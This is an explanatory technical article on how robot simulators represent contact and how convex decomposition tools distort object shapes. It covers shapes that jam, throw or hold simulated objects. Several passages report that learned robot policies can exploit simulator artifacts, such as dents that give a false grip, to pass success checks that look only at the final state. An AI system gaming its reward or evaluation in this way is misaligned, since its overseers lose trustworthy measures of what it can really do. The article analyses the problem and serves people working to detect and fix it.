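# Collision errors in robot simulators and the learned policies that exploit them

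## How a robot simulator represents contact and scores a policy

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move, such as when a motor turns, a cup falls or a finger presses on a handle. Researchers use simulators to train robots and to compare trained robots. A collision error is a fault in how the simulator computes touch. Simulated objects may pass through each other, collide where real ones would have a gap between them, or fly apart because of a contact that never took place. A robot can then fail at a task it has mastered, or succeed by a method that would not work on a real object such as a kitchen cabinet.

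Practice on real robots takes a lot of time, labor and equipment. *An Open-source Recipe for Building Simulated Robot Manipulation Benchmarks* (Gu, Chen and colleagues) gives the example of Google's SayCan, which used 68,000 demonstrations that people recorded over eleven months by steering ten robots. A simulator has no hardware to maintain and resets at once. But learning by trial and error takes so many trials that the simulator's speed becomes the limit. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) says it can require days or years of simulation, or billions of calls to the simulator. Designers therefore simplify wherever they can, including in the shapes of objects.

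### Visual mesh and collision shape

A simulator usually holds two versions of each object. The visual mesh is the detailed surface, made of many small triangles, that the simulator draws on the screen and in the images from the robot's simulated cameras. The collision shape is a simpler geometry, and the simulator uses only this shape to decide what touches what. Gu and colleagues note that the two can differ a good deal. A robot that works from camera images sees the visual mesh but makes contact with the collision shape.

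Most engines are built for convex collision shapes. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball or a brick but not a mug, a bucket or an open drawer. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a physics engine common in robot learning, explains that the engine draws a mesh with hollows as given but collides it as its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses it. NVIDIA, whose PhysX engine runs under many robot benchmarks, shows the result with a barstool in its *Rigid-Body Simulation*. The hull fills the space between the stool's legs, so when the stool falls onto a cube, the cube hits the hull where the space looks empty. According to ros2_control's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries*, a guide for users of a robot-control framework, a single hull keeps the robot from interacting with any meaningful feature of the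 object. For example, a robot can't reach into a drawer or put a finger through a handle if a hull fills the opening.

The usual remedy is convex decomposition, which approximates the shape with a set of convex pieces. A cup, for example, becomes a floor and a ring of wall segments. Programs such as V-HACD and CoACD do this automatically, but the user still chooses how many pieces to allow. More pieces fit the shape more closely but slow the simulation. For a cabinet, Gu and colleagues advise modelling the handles in more detail and the rest coarsely. This is sensible if the robot uses the handle, but contact anywhere else on the cabinet is simulated with the coarse shape.

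Engines insist on convex shapes because convexity makes it easier to compute how far apart two shapes are, or how deeply they overlap, and an engine has to do this thousands of times a second. Both quantities can be found from the set of all differences *a* − *b*, where *a* is a point of the first shape and *b* is a point of the second. If the shapes share no point, the distance from the origin to this set is the gap between them. If they do share a point, one of the differences is zero, so the set contains the origin, and the shortest way out of the set gives the depth of the overlap and the direction in which to undo it. When both shapes are convex, the set of differences is convex too, so a search that keeps moving closer to the origin cannot get stuck at a false nearest point. The standard method, GJK (after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi), avoids building the set. It repeatedly finds the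 point of each shape that lies farthest in a given direction, which takes little computation for a convex shape. A companion method called EPA finds the depth when the shapes overlap.

If a shape is hollow, the search can settle on the wrong spot. Depth also becomes ambiguous, because a marble pressed into the wall of a cup could leave towards the inside or the outside. Erin Catto, who wrote the 2D game physics engine Box2D, argues for convex pieces because they have a clear inside and outside.

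One exception is the signed distance field, a grid of numbers around an object, each giving the distance to the nearest surface, with a minus sign for points inside. It works for hollow shapes, and PhysX and several newer engines accept it. *Lodos* (2026), for example, describes a simulator that covers one object with small spheres, as many as about 10,000 on a very complex surface, and looks each of them up in the other object's field. But the grids use a lot of memory, and NVIDIA cautions that thin parts may not collide at all if the grid is too coarse. MuJoCo's developers still recommend convex pieces in most cases because, although they take some work to prepare, the simulation then runs faster and more stably.

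### One physics step

Suppose a robot has to open a cabinet drawer. A cabinet is an articulated object, meaning that it has parts that turn on hinges or run on slides. *ManiSkill* (Mu, Ling and colleagues, 2021) includes this task in its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing methods. A robot with one arm and 13 joints must open a designated drawer, out of 70 drawers on 35 cabinets. Say the fingers are already behind the handle and the arm is about to pull.

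The simulator advances in short increments called physics steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of 2 to 4 milliseconds in three current benchmarks, with tens of steps for each command from the robot's control program. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), a paper on a new method for computing contact forces, divides a typical step into collision detection, contact resolution and time integration. The control program issues its command before these stages begin.

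The command is typically a target position for each joint. A controller turns it into a force:

force = *P* × (target position − current position) − *D* × current velocity

The constant *P* (stiffness) sets how hard the joint pulls towards its target, and *D* (damping) sets how strongly it resists speed. A command sets only the target, so the arm may lag behind it. If something holds the drawer shut, the position error stays large and the joint keeps pulling.

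Next the simulator looks for pairs of shapes that might be touching. With *n* shapes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a robot and cabinet made of 300 convex pieces have 44,850. Checking all of them closely would take too long, so a first pass called the broad phase puts a simple box around each shape and discards every pair whose boxes do not overlap. Engines also skip some pairs by rule. MuJoCo by default ignores contact between two parts that share a joint, since they would otherwise rub against each other permanently. This rule does not apply when one of the two parts is the fixed world, which matters for furniture. A cabinet with no joint between it and the floor counts as part of the world, so its drawers can collide with it. Two drawers in the same cabinet can collide with each other in any case, because no joint links them directly.

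For the pairs that remain, the narrow phase runs GJK or a similar method and outputs a list of contacts. *Collisions*, part of the manual for Newton, a recent engine that runs on graphics processors, describes a contact as a point on each shape, a direction from one shape to the other, and a signed distance that is negative when the shapes overlap. In the drawer scene, there might be a few contacts between the fingers and the handle, each a fraction of a millimetre deep.

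The contact solver, which computes the forces or changes in velocity that keep bodies apart, then receives only this list and never uses the mesh. Newton's developers present this as an advantage, and it does improve speed, since a mesh of several hundred thousand triangles is reduced to a handful of contacts. However, the solver cannot distinguish a contact with the real handle from a contact with a bump that the decomposition added, because each is represented only by a point, a direction and a depth.

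For each contact the solver then looks for a push λ and a speed of separation *c* that satisfy three conditions:

λ ≥ 0,  *c* ≥ *c*\*,  λ(*c* − *c*\*) = 0

The first condition means that surfaces can push but never pull. In the second, *c*\* is the minimum speed at which the surfaces must separate to avoid sinking into each other, and it is normally zero for two surfaces that just touch. The third allows a push only where the surfaces would otherwise separate more slowly than *c*\*. Friction adds a sideways force of at most μλ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Engines differ in how strictly they enforce these conditions, and MuJoCo softens them by design, on the grounds that real materials give a little. In the drawer scene, the fingers push the handle outwards, the slide prevents motion in any other direction, and the drawer picks up speed along its rails.

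Some overlap is unavoidable because the simulator advances in discrete time steps, so a finger just short of the handle at one step may be slightly inside it at the next. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the common correction, which raises *c*\* in proportion to the depth of the overlap, so deeper contacts separate faster. To clear an overlap of 1 millimetre within a single step of 4 milliseconds, the surfaces have to separate at 0.25 metres per second. This correction is harmless when the depth is small and correct, but the simulator sets the speed from the depth in the contact list even when that depth is wrong.

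Finally, the simulator multiplies the new velocities by the length of the step to get new positions, and the cycle starts again. Simulating two seconds of pulling takes 500 steps of 4 milliseconds each.

### Policy, reward and success check

The policy is the control program that issues the commands, a learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. Mu and colleagues describe each task by its possible states, the robot's possible actions, the physics that leads from one state to the next, a variable that records success, and a function that produces the robot's observations. In this scheme, the physics uses the collision shape and the observation function uses the visual mesh, and the two need not match.

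Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The simplest reward is a single point for success, but a robot that moves at random may never open a drawer and so never score. Mu and colleagues therefore wrote a reward in stages. The robot first earns more as its gripper gets closer to the handle, then earns more as the drawer opens further. Once the drawer is open far enough, the robot loses points for any remaining speed, so that everything comes to rest. They trained a separate policy for each object, for two million steps, because one policy for many objects did not work, so each policy trained on only one set of collision shapes. In a test with half as much training, the success rate fell from 100% with one cabinet to 2% with ten and zero with twenty.

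The cross-entropy method plans by sampling, without a policy. It draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each in the simulator, keeps the few that earn the most reward, draws the next batch near those, and repeats. When it found a way to complete a ManiSkill task, it did so within 15 minutes on 20 processors, but each solution worked from only one starting position. Gu and colleagues recommend such planning for difficult tasks when a good reward is available, and reinforcement learning when many solutions are needed.

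A short script called the success check decides whether an attempt counts, usually by looking at the final state. In ManiSkill, the drawer must reach 90% of its full travel and then stay still for a while. An attempt fails after 200 steps, which is 2 seconds of simulated time according to *Let's Handle It* (2022), an entry in a competition on the benchmark. Mu and colleagues write, "We do not constrain how the door/drawer is opened," so the robot may pull the handle or grab the side. This is reasonable, because requiring the handle would reject other valid methods. But the script checks only the drawer's position and speed, not which contact moved it. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the main suites for comparing robot policies and found that all of them score the final state without examining the physics that led to it. The published result is a success rate, the number of successes divided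 by the number of attempts.

### Three ways an error can matter

An error can block a task that should be possible. Mu and colleagues found that certain drawers stuck in the simulator because collision shapes overlapped where they should not have. A robot can grip the handle of such a drawer and pull with all the force its motors allow without opening it. This counts as the same failure in the success rate as never finding the handle.

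An error can also let a policy succeed in simulation with a motion that would fail in reality. The same team reports that V-HACD sometimes leaves dents in smooth surfaces, "which agents can take advantage of". A fingertip could catch in a dent on a flat drawer front and drag the drawer open, whereas it would slide off the real front. Whether an error blocks or helps a policy may depend on how the robot does the task. If a hull fills the gap behind a handle, a finger can no longer hook the handle, but the filled-in shape has more surface to pinch than the real bar.

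An error can also change an outcome by accident. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues recorded, a policy set a can down inside a basket and let go, the contact solver threw the can out, and the success check recorded a failure. The policy did not need the throw and did nothing to cause it. On the same task, a thrown can may also land back in the basket, and then the check records a success. Accidents like these can raise or lower a success rate, whereas errors that block a policy can only lower it and errors that help can only raise it.

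## How convex decomposition distorts an object's shape

Many of the errors that block or help a policy begin before the simulator runs, when a program replaces an object's mesh with convex pieces. For example, the cross-section of a U-shaped drawer handle might consist of a 120 by 12 mm bar with a 12 by 30 mm leg at each end, for a total area of 2,160 mm². Its convex hull is a 120 by 42 mm rectangle with an area of 5,040 mm², so more than half of the hull is space that a finger should be able to enter. Three rectangles, one for the bar and one for each leg, reproduce the cross-section exactly.

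Few real meshes divide neatly into convex pieces. A detailed mesh has thousands of slight hollows between its triangles, and an exact decomposition has to cut at every one. Lien and Amato (2006), in *Approximate Convex Decomposition of Polyhedra*, tried this on Armadillo, a test model with 500,000 edges. Their program had produced more than 726,240 pieces when it ran out of disk space after nearly four hours. Looking for the smallest possible set of exact pieces does not help either, because that problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently for every shape (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search*).

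Lien and Amato instead accept pieces that are nearly convex. They measure concavity by imagining a balloon that starts in the shape of the piece and inflates until it fills the hull. The concavity is the longest distance that any point on the balloon travels, which is 30 mm for the U-shaped handle. A piece passes if its concavity is at most a tolerance τ, so setting τ to zero gives an exact decomposition. With some tolerance, Armadillo needed only 98 pieces and 232 seconds. Lien and Amato consider the lost detail acceptable because many applications need only an object's main structure, but a robot may need the detail. If τ is more than 30 mm, the handle passes as a single piece and its hull fills the opening.

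### V-HACD

V-HACD is one of the most widely used programs for approximate decomposition. It works on voxels, the small cubes of a three-dimensional grid. The source code of version 4.1, which Mamou, in *VHACD.h*, published with comments, goes through these steps:

1. Scale the mesh so that its longest side has length 1, and fill it with voxels. The default resolution is 400,000.
2. Wrap a hull around the voxels and compare the two volumes. If they differ by less than 1%, the piece is finished.
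3. Otherwise, cut the piece in two halfway along its longest side, and repeat step 2 on each half. Cutting also stops after about ten rounds, or once a piece is only about two voxels wide in every direction.
4. If more than 64 pieces remain, merge them in pairs until 64 are left.
5. Reduce each hull to at most 64 corners and move the corners onto the original surface.

Cuts at the halfway point rarely meet the object's corners. On the U-shaped handle, the first cut goes through the middle of the bar and leaves two L-shapes. Each further cut trims off a convex block but leaves a smaller L around the inner corner. The program needs at least a dozen pieces to get within 1% of the handle's volume, although three would fit exactly. Mamou's code includes an option that searches for a better plane, but it is experimental and off by default.

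Merging then removes surplus pieces, and this step can close an opening that the cuts had preserved. V-HACD gives each pair of hulls a cost:

cost = |*V*₁ + *V*₂ − *V*₁₂| / *V*

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the volumes of the two hulls, *V*₁₂ is the volume of a single hull around both, and *V* is the volume of the hull around the whole object. The program first merges the pair whose merge adds the least volume. It therefore fills small gaps before large ones, even if a small gap is the only place where a robot can grip the object.

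Earlier versions of V-HACD worked differently, which matters for older studies. The first release stopped at a maximum concavity of 0.01 and sampled several positions and angles for each cut, according to its author's blog (kmamou, 2012). Version 4 replaced that threshold with one based on the percentage of volume, according to the notes in the *V-HACD* GitHub repository. Wei and colleagues criticise the earlier design, which chose the plane that gave the best result after a single cut.

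Wei and colleagues also object to the voxels that both V-HACD designs use. Voxels turn a slanted or curved surface into a staircase, and a convex hull around a staircase has more volume than the steps. With a grid of 64 voxels along each side, they found this difference noticeable even for shapes that were already convex, so V-HACD could keep cutting a shape that needed no cuts. Version 4 can recognise a convex mesh at the start and stop, but this doesn't help when the convex part belongs to a larger object.

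V-HACD's accuracy also depends on its settings. ManKier's *TestVHACD* (2023), a manual for the command-line version, gives defaults of 100,000 voxels and 32 hulls, lower than those in Mamou's code, and describes them as suited to a fast and basic approximation. For the most accurate results, it suggests ten million voxels, 128 hulls and a volume error of 0.01%, which can take several minutes per object. Two datasets made with V-HACD can therefore differ a hundredfold in voxel count.

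### CoACD

Wei and colleagues wrote CoACD because earlier programs judged a hull either by its volume or by the distance between surfaces, and both measures can miss an opening. Distance can miss the mouth of a thin hollow ball, because the hull's surface is close to the ball's surface everywhere, even though the hull fills the whole interior. If a solid ball has a deep, narrow hole, filling it barely changes the total volume, so a volume measure can miss it.

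CoACD's measure combines both checks by means of the Hausdorff distance between two sets of points. To compute this distance, take every point in either set, find how far it is from the nearest point of the other set, and keep the largest result. CoACD compares the piece with its hull in this way twice, once with points on their surfaces and once with points in their interiors:

concavity = max(surface distance, interior distance)

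The interior distance detects the error in the hollow ball, and the surface distance detects the error in the deep hole. For the U-shaped handle, both distances are 30 mm, because the middle of the open side, which the hull closes, is 30 mm from the bar.

Sampling the interior takes a long time, so CoACD replaces the interior distance with an estimate based on volume:

concavity ≈ max(surface distance, 0.3*R*),  *R* = ∛(3Δ / 4π)

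Δ is the volume that the hull adds, and *R* is the radius of a ball with that volume. If the handle is 12 mm high, the hull adds 34,560 cubic millimetres and *R* is about 20 mm. The estimate is then max(30, 6), which is still 30 mm.

Because the program multiplies *R* by 0.3, its threshold is not a strict limit on the error. Wei and colleagues say that robot simulation needs a limit on the worst error anywhere on the shape, and they prove that √2 × max(surface distance, *R*) is never smaller than the true concavity. That proof relies on the full *R*. With 0.3*R*, by the inequality in their proof, a piece that passes at a threshold ε could still have a point in its hull almost 3.5ε from the real shape. They chose 0.3 because it was the average ratio in their data. The estimate came within 0.02 or within 20% of the full measure for more than 94% of 13,536 shapes, so large errors in the estimate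 should be uncommon.

CoACD cuts the triangle mesh directly, which avoids the staircases. Each cut is a flat plane, so the hulls on its two sides cannot overlap. CoACD considers 20 evenly spaced planes along each of the three axes. Before each cut, it runs 500 rounds of a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. Each sequence is four cuts long, and its score depends on the worst remaining concavity after each cut. CoACD keeps only the first cut of the best sequence, adjusts its position slightly, and searches again. Once every piece's concavity is below the threshold, which was 0.05 in most of the tests, it merges neighbours whose joint hull would also be below the threshold.

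Planning several cuts ahead divides the handle into fewer pieces. To save time, the search measures concavity by *R* alone. A cut through the middle of the bar leaves two L-shapes, each with an *R* of 12.7 mm, while a cut along the inner edge of one leg leaves a single L-shape with an *R* of 16.0 mm. A program that looks at one cut at a time chooses the middle, then needs two more cuts and ends up with four pieces. After the edge cut, only one more cut is needed, which makes three pieces. The tree search chooses the edge cut because the worst remaining *R*, averaged over four cuts, is 4.0 mm, compared with 6.4 mm for the middle cut.

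Wei and colleagues ran V-HACD at fine settings, measured the concavity of each result, and required CoACD to do at least as well. PartNet-Mobility, which also supplied ManiSkill's cabinets, is a collection of 2,346 household objects with moving parts. On these objects, V-HACD used an average of 44.6 pieces per part and CoACD used 20.1. On 61 models that were mostly animals and people, the averages were 60.2 and 29.8. Running times were similar, at a little over three to four minutes. The comparison somewhat favours CoACD because both programs were scored by the measure CoACD was designed to reduce, but V-HACD also did worse in the pictures. It often closed toaster slots, kettle spouts and the rings of scissors, sometimes with a thin plate across the opening, and it filled the handles in a drawer-opening experiment even at a tiny threshold.

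*VisACD* (Fokin and Savva, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in CoACD. First, its cutting planes are aligned with the mesh's coordinate axes, so the result depends on how the object is oriented. If the U-shaped handle is tilted by 30 degrees in the file, no such plane runs along its legs, and three pieces are no longer enough. CoACD has an optional step that aligns the axes with the object's main directions, which would help with a handle but less with an object whose parts point in many directions. Second, the paper reports that CoACD's merging step produces overlapping hulls in 35% of cases, although the cuts themselves do not.

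Their own program, VisACD, draws straight lines between pairs of mesh vertices and keeps those that run entirely outside the object. A convex shape has no such lines, while a handle has many across its opening. The program looks for the plane that crosses lines with the greatest total length. It can score a plane without cutting the mesh, so it compares over a thousand planes per step, at any angle, while CoACD compares 60. To reach nearly the same concavity on 1,000 varied models, VisACD needed an average of 45.4 pieces and CoACD 58.3. On PartNet-Mobility the averages were almost equal, at 35.1 and 35.6, probably because furniture is mostly straight and already lined up with the axes. VisACD ignores lines that stay within a small distance of the surface, so shallow grooves can still disappear.

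Fokin and Savva's comparison with V-HACD is less reliable. They list V-HACD as producing 57.6 pieces with a concavity of 0.118 on the animal and human models. Wei and colleagues report the same numbers for HACD, V-HACD's predecessor, and give 60.2 pieces and 0.067 for V-HACD. This looks like a copying mistake that makes V-HACD seem less accurate than it was.

### How the tolerance scales with the object

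All these thresholds are relative in some way, so the same handle can keep its opening in one file and lose it in another. Suppose the U-shaped handle is on a drawer 600 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 200 mm high. Wei and colleagues decompose each moving part separately, but the drawer and its handle move together, so they count as one part.

V-HACD's 1% test compares each piece with its own hull, so it does not depend directly on the size of the object, but the voxel size does. If 400,000 voxels fill the drawer's bounding box evenly, each is about 5 mm wide, and the 12 mm bar is only two or three voxels thick. The command-line tool's default gives voxels of about 8 mm, and the ten million suggested on ManKier for accuracy give just under 2 mm. If V-HACD processed the handle alone, the voxels would be at least five times finer than on the drawer, because the program scales each mesh by its longest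 side.

The penalty for merging depends even more on size. Filling the whole opening adds 34,560 cubic millimetres, which is 57% of the volume of the handle's own hull but only about 0.06% of the drawer's. On the drawer, V-HACD therefore gives these merges some of the lowest penalties of any available.

CoACD's threshold is a distance, and Wei and colleagues suggest reading it as the amount by which the shape may thicken. They do not state a unit for its value of 0.05. For HACD, *HACD parameters* (kmamou, 2011) gives an explicit rule, in which a scale factor expresses concavity relative to a fixed size. If CoACD's threshold is likewise relative to the object, its value in millimetres depends on whether the scaled mesh has a longest side of 1, as in V-HACD, or runs from −1 to 1, another common choice.

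| Part in the file | Longest side | 0.05 if the longest side is 1 | 0.05 if the longest side is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle alone | 120 mm | 6 mm | 3 mm |
| Drawer with handle | 600 mm | 30 mm | 15 mm |
| Wardrobe door with the same handle | 1,800 mm | 90 mm | 45 mm |

The opening has a concavity of 30 mm. This is far above the tolerance when the handle is alone, close to the tolerance on the drawer, and well below it on the wardrobe door, where CoACD may leave the handle as one solid block. The opening is even easier to fill while the handle is still attached to the drawer front, because the front closes the fourth side and no point inside is more than 15 mm from solid material. A user can avoid this by decomposing the handle as a separate mesh or by lowering the threshold for the whole part, although a lower threshold creates more pieces everywhere else. Wei and colleagues mention adaptive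 thresholds for different parts as future work.

### Types of shape error

The errors from convex decomposition fall into six types, and an object may have several of them. The causes in the table follow from how the decomposition programs work.

| Error | Likely cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filled hole | One hull spans an opening, or a thin plate closes it | A finger cannot enter a handle |
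| Swelling | Each hull encloses its piece and fills any hollow in it | A drawer rubs against its frame |
| Bump | Neighbouring hulls stick out by different amounts | A rolling ball stops or changes direction |
| Seam | Two pieces meet with a step or a groove between them | A sliding fingertip catches |
| Dent | A hull loses corners, or its corners move too far inwards | A flat surface offers a grip |
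| Broken thin wall | The wall is thinner than a voxel, or the mesh has a gap | An object passes through the wall |

Swelling is hard to avoid because a convex hull always contains the piece it replaces. Suppose the wall of a round bucket has an inner radius *r* and consists of *n* equal segments. Each hull replaces a curved stretch of the inner wall with a straight one, which reaches into the bucket by *r*(1 − cos(180°/*n*)) at its midpoint. Doubling the number of segments cuts this error to about a quarter. For a radius of 150 mm, it is about 5 mm with 12 segments and 1.3 mm with 24.

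Even slight swelling can matter where parts fit closely. In *Real-IKEA*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 1,079 simulated furniture models from 83 real IKEA handles and knobs. Before running CoACD, they scaled down or clipped some parts by hand to offset the expected swelling, which could otherwise make a drawer face that sits flush with the cabinet stick to the frame.

Dents are harder to explain, since hulls normally add material. They may come from V-HACD's last step, which simplifies each hull and moves its corners onto the original surface. Mamou notes that a bug in this step occasionally produced artifacts until version 4.0 fixed it. The ManiSkill team found dents in 2021 but did not trace them to a particular step, so the bug is only a possible cause.

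By default, V-HACD fills the grid from outside the object and treats any cells the fill doesn't reach as solid. If the mesh has a small gap, the fill gets inside and V-HACD treats a solid object as a hollow skin. Mamou offers an alternative that sends rays through the grid to decide what is inside, but the user has to know about the gap to select it.

Mu and colleagues illustrate several of these errors with a bucket from ManiSkill. V-HACD's version had 2,340 faces, missed details of the original, and had bumps and seams that the visual mesh lacked. A version that the team decomposed by hand had only 1,445 faces and followed the bucket more closely, probably because a person can see that a bucket is a ring of similar wall segments and place the cuts accordingly. The inside of the bucket matters in this benchmark because a robot has to lift a bucket containing a ball onto a platform, and the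 attempt fails if the ball falls out, so the team processed the benchmark's buckets by hand. However, the comparison consists of a picture of one bucket and two face counts, and Mu and colleagues do not report how far either version was from the original surface.

### Measuring the distortion

Xu and colleagues propose a measurement of this kind. They spread points densely over the visual mesh, giving a set *P*, and over the collision shape, giving a set *Q*. For each point *q* in *Q* they find the nearest point in *P*, and then they average the distances:

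*E*(*Q*→*P*) = (1/|*Q*|) Σ dist(*q*, *P*)

|*Q*| is the number of points in *Q*. The same calculation from *P* to *Q* gives *E*(*P*→*Q*). Both directions are necessary because each can miss something. If a decomposition left out one leg of the handle, for example, the remaining collision surface would still lie almost entirely on the visual mesh, and only the points on the missing leg would register a large distance.

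On the cross-section of the U-shaped handle, a single hull gives an *E*(*Q*→*P*) of 6.1 mm and an *E*(*P*→*Q*) of 4.5 mm. Both are much smaller than the 30 mm depth of the opening, because most of the hull's outline coincides with the handle and contributes distances of zero. The median distance from *Q* to *P* is zero for the same reason, but the 90th percentile is 30 mm. If the points also covered a whole drawer, the averages would shrink further. The measure therefore works best on the handle alone, and the high percentiles are more informative than the mean. The measure also doesn't distinguish a bump from a dent, because distances have no sign.

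Xu and colleagues applied it to their handles and knobs and report the mean, median and 90th percentile. Their CoACD shapes deviated much less than the baseline shapes on all three. They present these results as charts and coloured surface maps without stating the values, which makes them hard to compare with other datasets. The maps show the baseline's largest errors in the loops of handles and in deep grooves, where a finger would go. The CoACD shapes kept the loops open and had small errors only at very sharp curves. But each CoACD model used hundreds of convex pieces, and the baseline appears to consist of coarse hulls, so the comparison shows more about what a detailed decomposition can achieve than about how CoACD performs at ordinary settings.

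Sometimes the engine replaces the mesh when it loads the file, so nobody chooses the decomposition. In *I2CD*, Wang, Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues (2026) measured how often this changes the shape. They used an AI model to generate meshes of 127 scanned everyday objects, each from a single image. They then loaded the meshes into four simulators and compared each supplied mesh with the shape the engine used for contact. They counted a shape as preserved if the volume the two shared was at least 90% of the volume they covered together.

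| Simulator and method | Shapes preserved |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo, single hull (default) | 40.2% |
| PyBullet, single hull (default) | 40.2% |
| Isaac Sim, single hull (default) | 40.5% |
| Genesis, simplified mesh with CoACD where needed (default) | 40.2% |
| Isaac Sim, built-in V-HACD | 26.8% |
| Isaac Sim, signed distance field | 100% |

A single hull was therefore the wrong shape for about 60% of the objects. Isaac Sim logged a warning about the replacement, but MuJoCo and PyBullet gave no message, so a user could easily miss it. The replacement also affected how the objects moved. After a short drop and ten seconds of simulation, 16% to 21% of them were still moving in MuJoCo and PyBullet.

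Surprisingly, the built-in decompositions did no better. Genesis reduces each mesh to 500 faces, then runs CoACD if a single hull would be off by more than 15%, as it was for 68 of the 127 objects. It still preserved no larger a share than MuJoCo did with hulls alone. The signed distance field kept the exact shape, but the engine crashed on six objects while preparing it. PyBullet can also keep a hollow mesh exactly, but two moving objects in that mode pass through each other.

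These percentages probably overstate the problem for carefully made assets. The generated meshes had about two million faces each, and 98% of a sample of 127 had edges where the triangles did not join properly, a defect that decomposition programs handle badly. The share that a hull preserves also depends on the objects, since a hull fits an orange much better than a mug. The test compares the engine's shape with the supplied mesh, so a faithful copy of a bad mesh counts as preserved.

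A 90% threshold is lenient for handles, however. Suppose the U-shaped handle sits on a solid drawer front of 600 by 200 by 20 mm, and a decomposition completely fills the handle's opening. The original and filled shapes would still share almost 99% of their combined volume. The filled shape would therefore pass Wang and colleagues' test, although a robot could no longer hook the handle.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether such differences affect a real robot. They placed 20 household objects and tools on a table and had a robot arm pick up each one while avoiding the other 19. A planning program worked out each motion in simulation, and the arm then carried it out. They ran five trials per object, or 100 for each kind of collision shape. A trial also counted as a failure if the planner could not find a motion in time.

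The robot succeeded in 5 of the 100 trials with single hulls and in 90 with CoACD's shapes, which were limited to 12 pieces per object. It succeeded in 85 with shapes from the team's own program, I2CD, which predicts up to 12 convex pieces directly from an image. The difference between I2CD and CoACD was not statistically significant. The single hulls filled so much of the space around and between the objects that the planner often could not find a way to reach in and grasp one.

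Twelve pieces were therefore enough for picking up objects in this scene. The robot moved slowly, though, and most of the remaining failures came from errors in locating the objects. Wang and colleagues expect surface detail to matter more when contact itself moves the object, as in pushing, but they did not test this.

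## How overlapping collision shapes jam, throw or hold objects

A simulated drawer can stick because its collision shape is slightly too wide for the cabinet. Suppose the visual mesh leaves a 2 mm gap on each side of the drawer. If convex decomposition makes the drawer's side 3 mm thicker and the cabinet wall 1 mm thicker, the collision shapes overlap by 2 mm, while the robot's camera images still show a gap.

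The contact solver then pushes the drawer away from both walls at once. The slide allows only motion in and out, so neither push can move the drawer, and the solver pushes again at the next step because the overlap is still there. The overlap requires a separation speed *c*\* above zero, but the slide keeps the actual speed *c* at zero. No push λ, however large, can satisfy *c* ≥ *c*\*, so with strictly hard contacts the result depends on when the solver stops iterating.

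MuJoCo always reaches a finite push because its contacts are soft. For a single contact at right angles to the slide, the formulas in MuJoCo's manual reduce to

λ = *k* × depth / *R*

where *k* is the stiffness of a virtual spring between the surfaces and *R* is a constant that is larger for softer contacts. The drawer sticks because each push allows friction of up to μλ. If both walls press with 100 newtons and μ is 0.5, friction can reach 50 newtons on each side, and the drawer stays shut until the robot pulls with more than 100.

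An overlap in the path of travel is worse. Many cabinets have a frame around the opening, and a swollen piece of the drawer may reach behind it. If the shortest way out of that overlap leads back into the cabinet, the contact acts as a stop and resists more strongly as the robot pulls harder. If a swollen piece overlaps the back panel instead, the contact pushes the drawer outwards, and it may start to open before the robot touches it.

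Mu and colleagues don't say how deep the overlaps were in ManiSkill's stuck drawers or which parts were involved. Either friction or a stop could have made the drawers stick.

An object can also get stuck between several pieces of the same shape. Erin Catto describes a table in Box2D made of three convex pieces, a top and two legs. A beam is jammed where the legs meet the top, so it overlaps all three. The engine handles the beam's contact with each piece separately, so the top pushes the beam down, the legs push it up, and it stays where it is. Catto fixes this by extending the legs up into the top. This closes the channel where the beam was caught, and the engine then ejects the beam immediately.

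The legs and the top now overlap, but this is harmless because they belong to the same rigid body. MuJoCo, too, never checks for collisions between shapes on the same body. Jams come from overlaps between separate bodies, such as a drawer and its cabinet, so the overlapping hulls that Fokin and Savva found in CoACD's output do not cause jams by themselves.

### Which parts can collide

Whether an overlap between drawer and cabinet has any effect depends on the engine's filtering rules. As described earlier, MuJoCo skips pairs of parts that share a joint unless one of them belongs to the fixed world. The same cabinet file can therefore behave differently depending on how the user places it in the scene:

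| Cabinet | Can a drawer touch the cabinet? | Can two drawers touch? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed to the floor | Yes | Yes |
| Free to slide or tip over | No | Yes |
| Moved directly by the user's program | No | Yes |

A drawer that jams in a fixed cabinet may slide freely in a loose one with the same overlap, because the simulator filters out contacts between the drawer and the loose cabinet. This filtering removes correct contacts along with false ones, so only the joint limit keeps the drawer from passing through the loose cabinet's back panel.

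MuJoCo lets users turn off the exception for linked parts, exclude a particular pair of bodies, or sort shapes into groups that don't collide with each other. Users can also list a pair of shapes explicitly, which overrides both the groups and the rule for linked parts. The same cabinet's drawers can therefore open in one benchmark but not in another that uses the same engine. A handle that a user has decomposed separately, as the previous section suggested, causes no trouble, because MuJoCo applies the rule for linked parts as if a handle and drawer with no joint between them were one body.

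### How an engine removes an overlap

When nothing holds the overlapping objects in place, depenetration moves them apart, and the main question is how fast. Chou (2013), in *Game Physics*, gives the standard formula, known as Baumgarte stabilization:

speed = β × depth / length of step

The constant β is the share of the overlap that the engine tries to remove in one step. Chou recommends a value between 0 and 1, usually close to 0, but says no value is right for every scene. If β is too small, objects sink into each other, and if it is too large, they fly apart.

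PhysX is designed to remove the whole overlap in a single step (β = 1). With a 21.5 mm overlap and a 4 ms step, the speed is 0.0215 / 0.004, or about 5.4 m/s. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that objects may "explode" if they overlap when the simulation starts, or if the user drastically shortens the time step during the simulation. The formula also explains the second case, because a 2 mm overlap gives 0.5 m/s with a 4 ms step but 2 m/s with a 1 ms step.

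Bullet, the engine behind PyBullet, has a setting that serves the same purpose as β. It has a separate setting for "split impulse", a method that moves objects apart without adding the correction to their lasting velocity.

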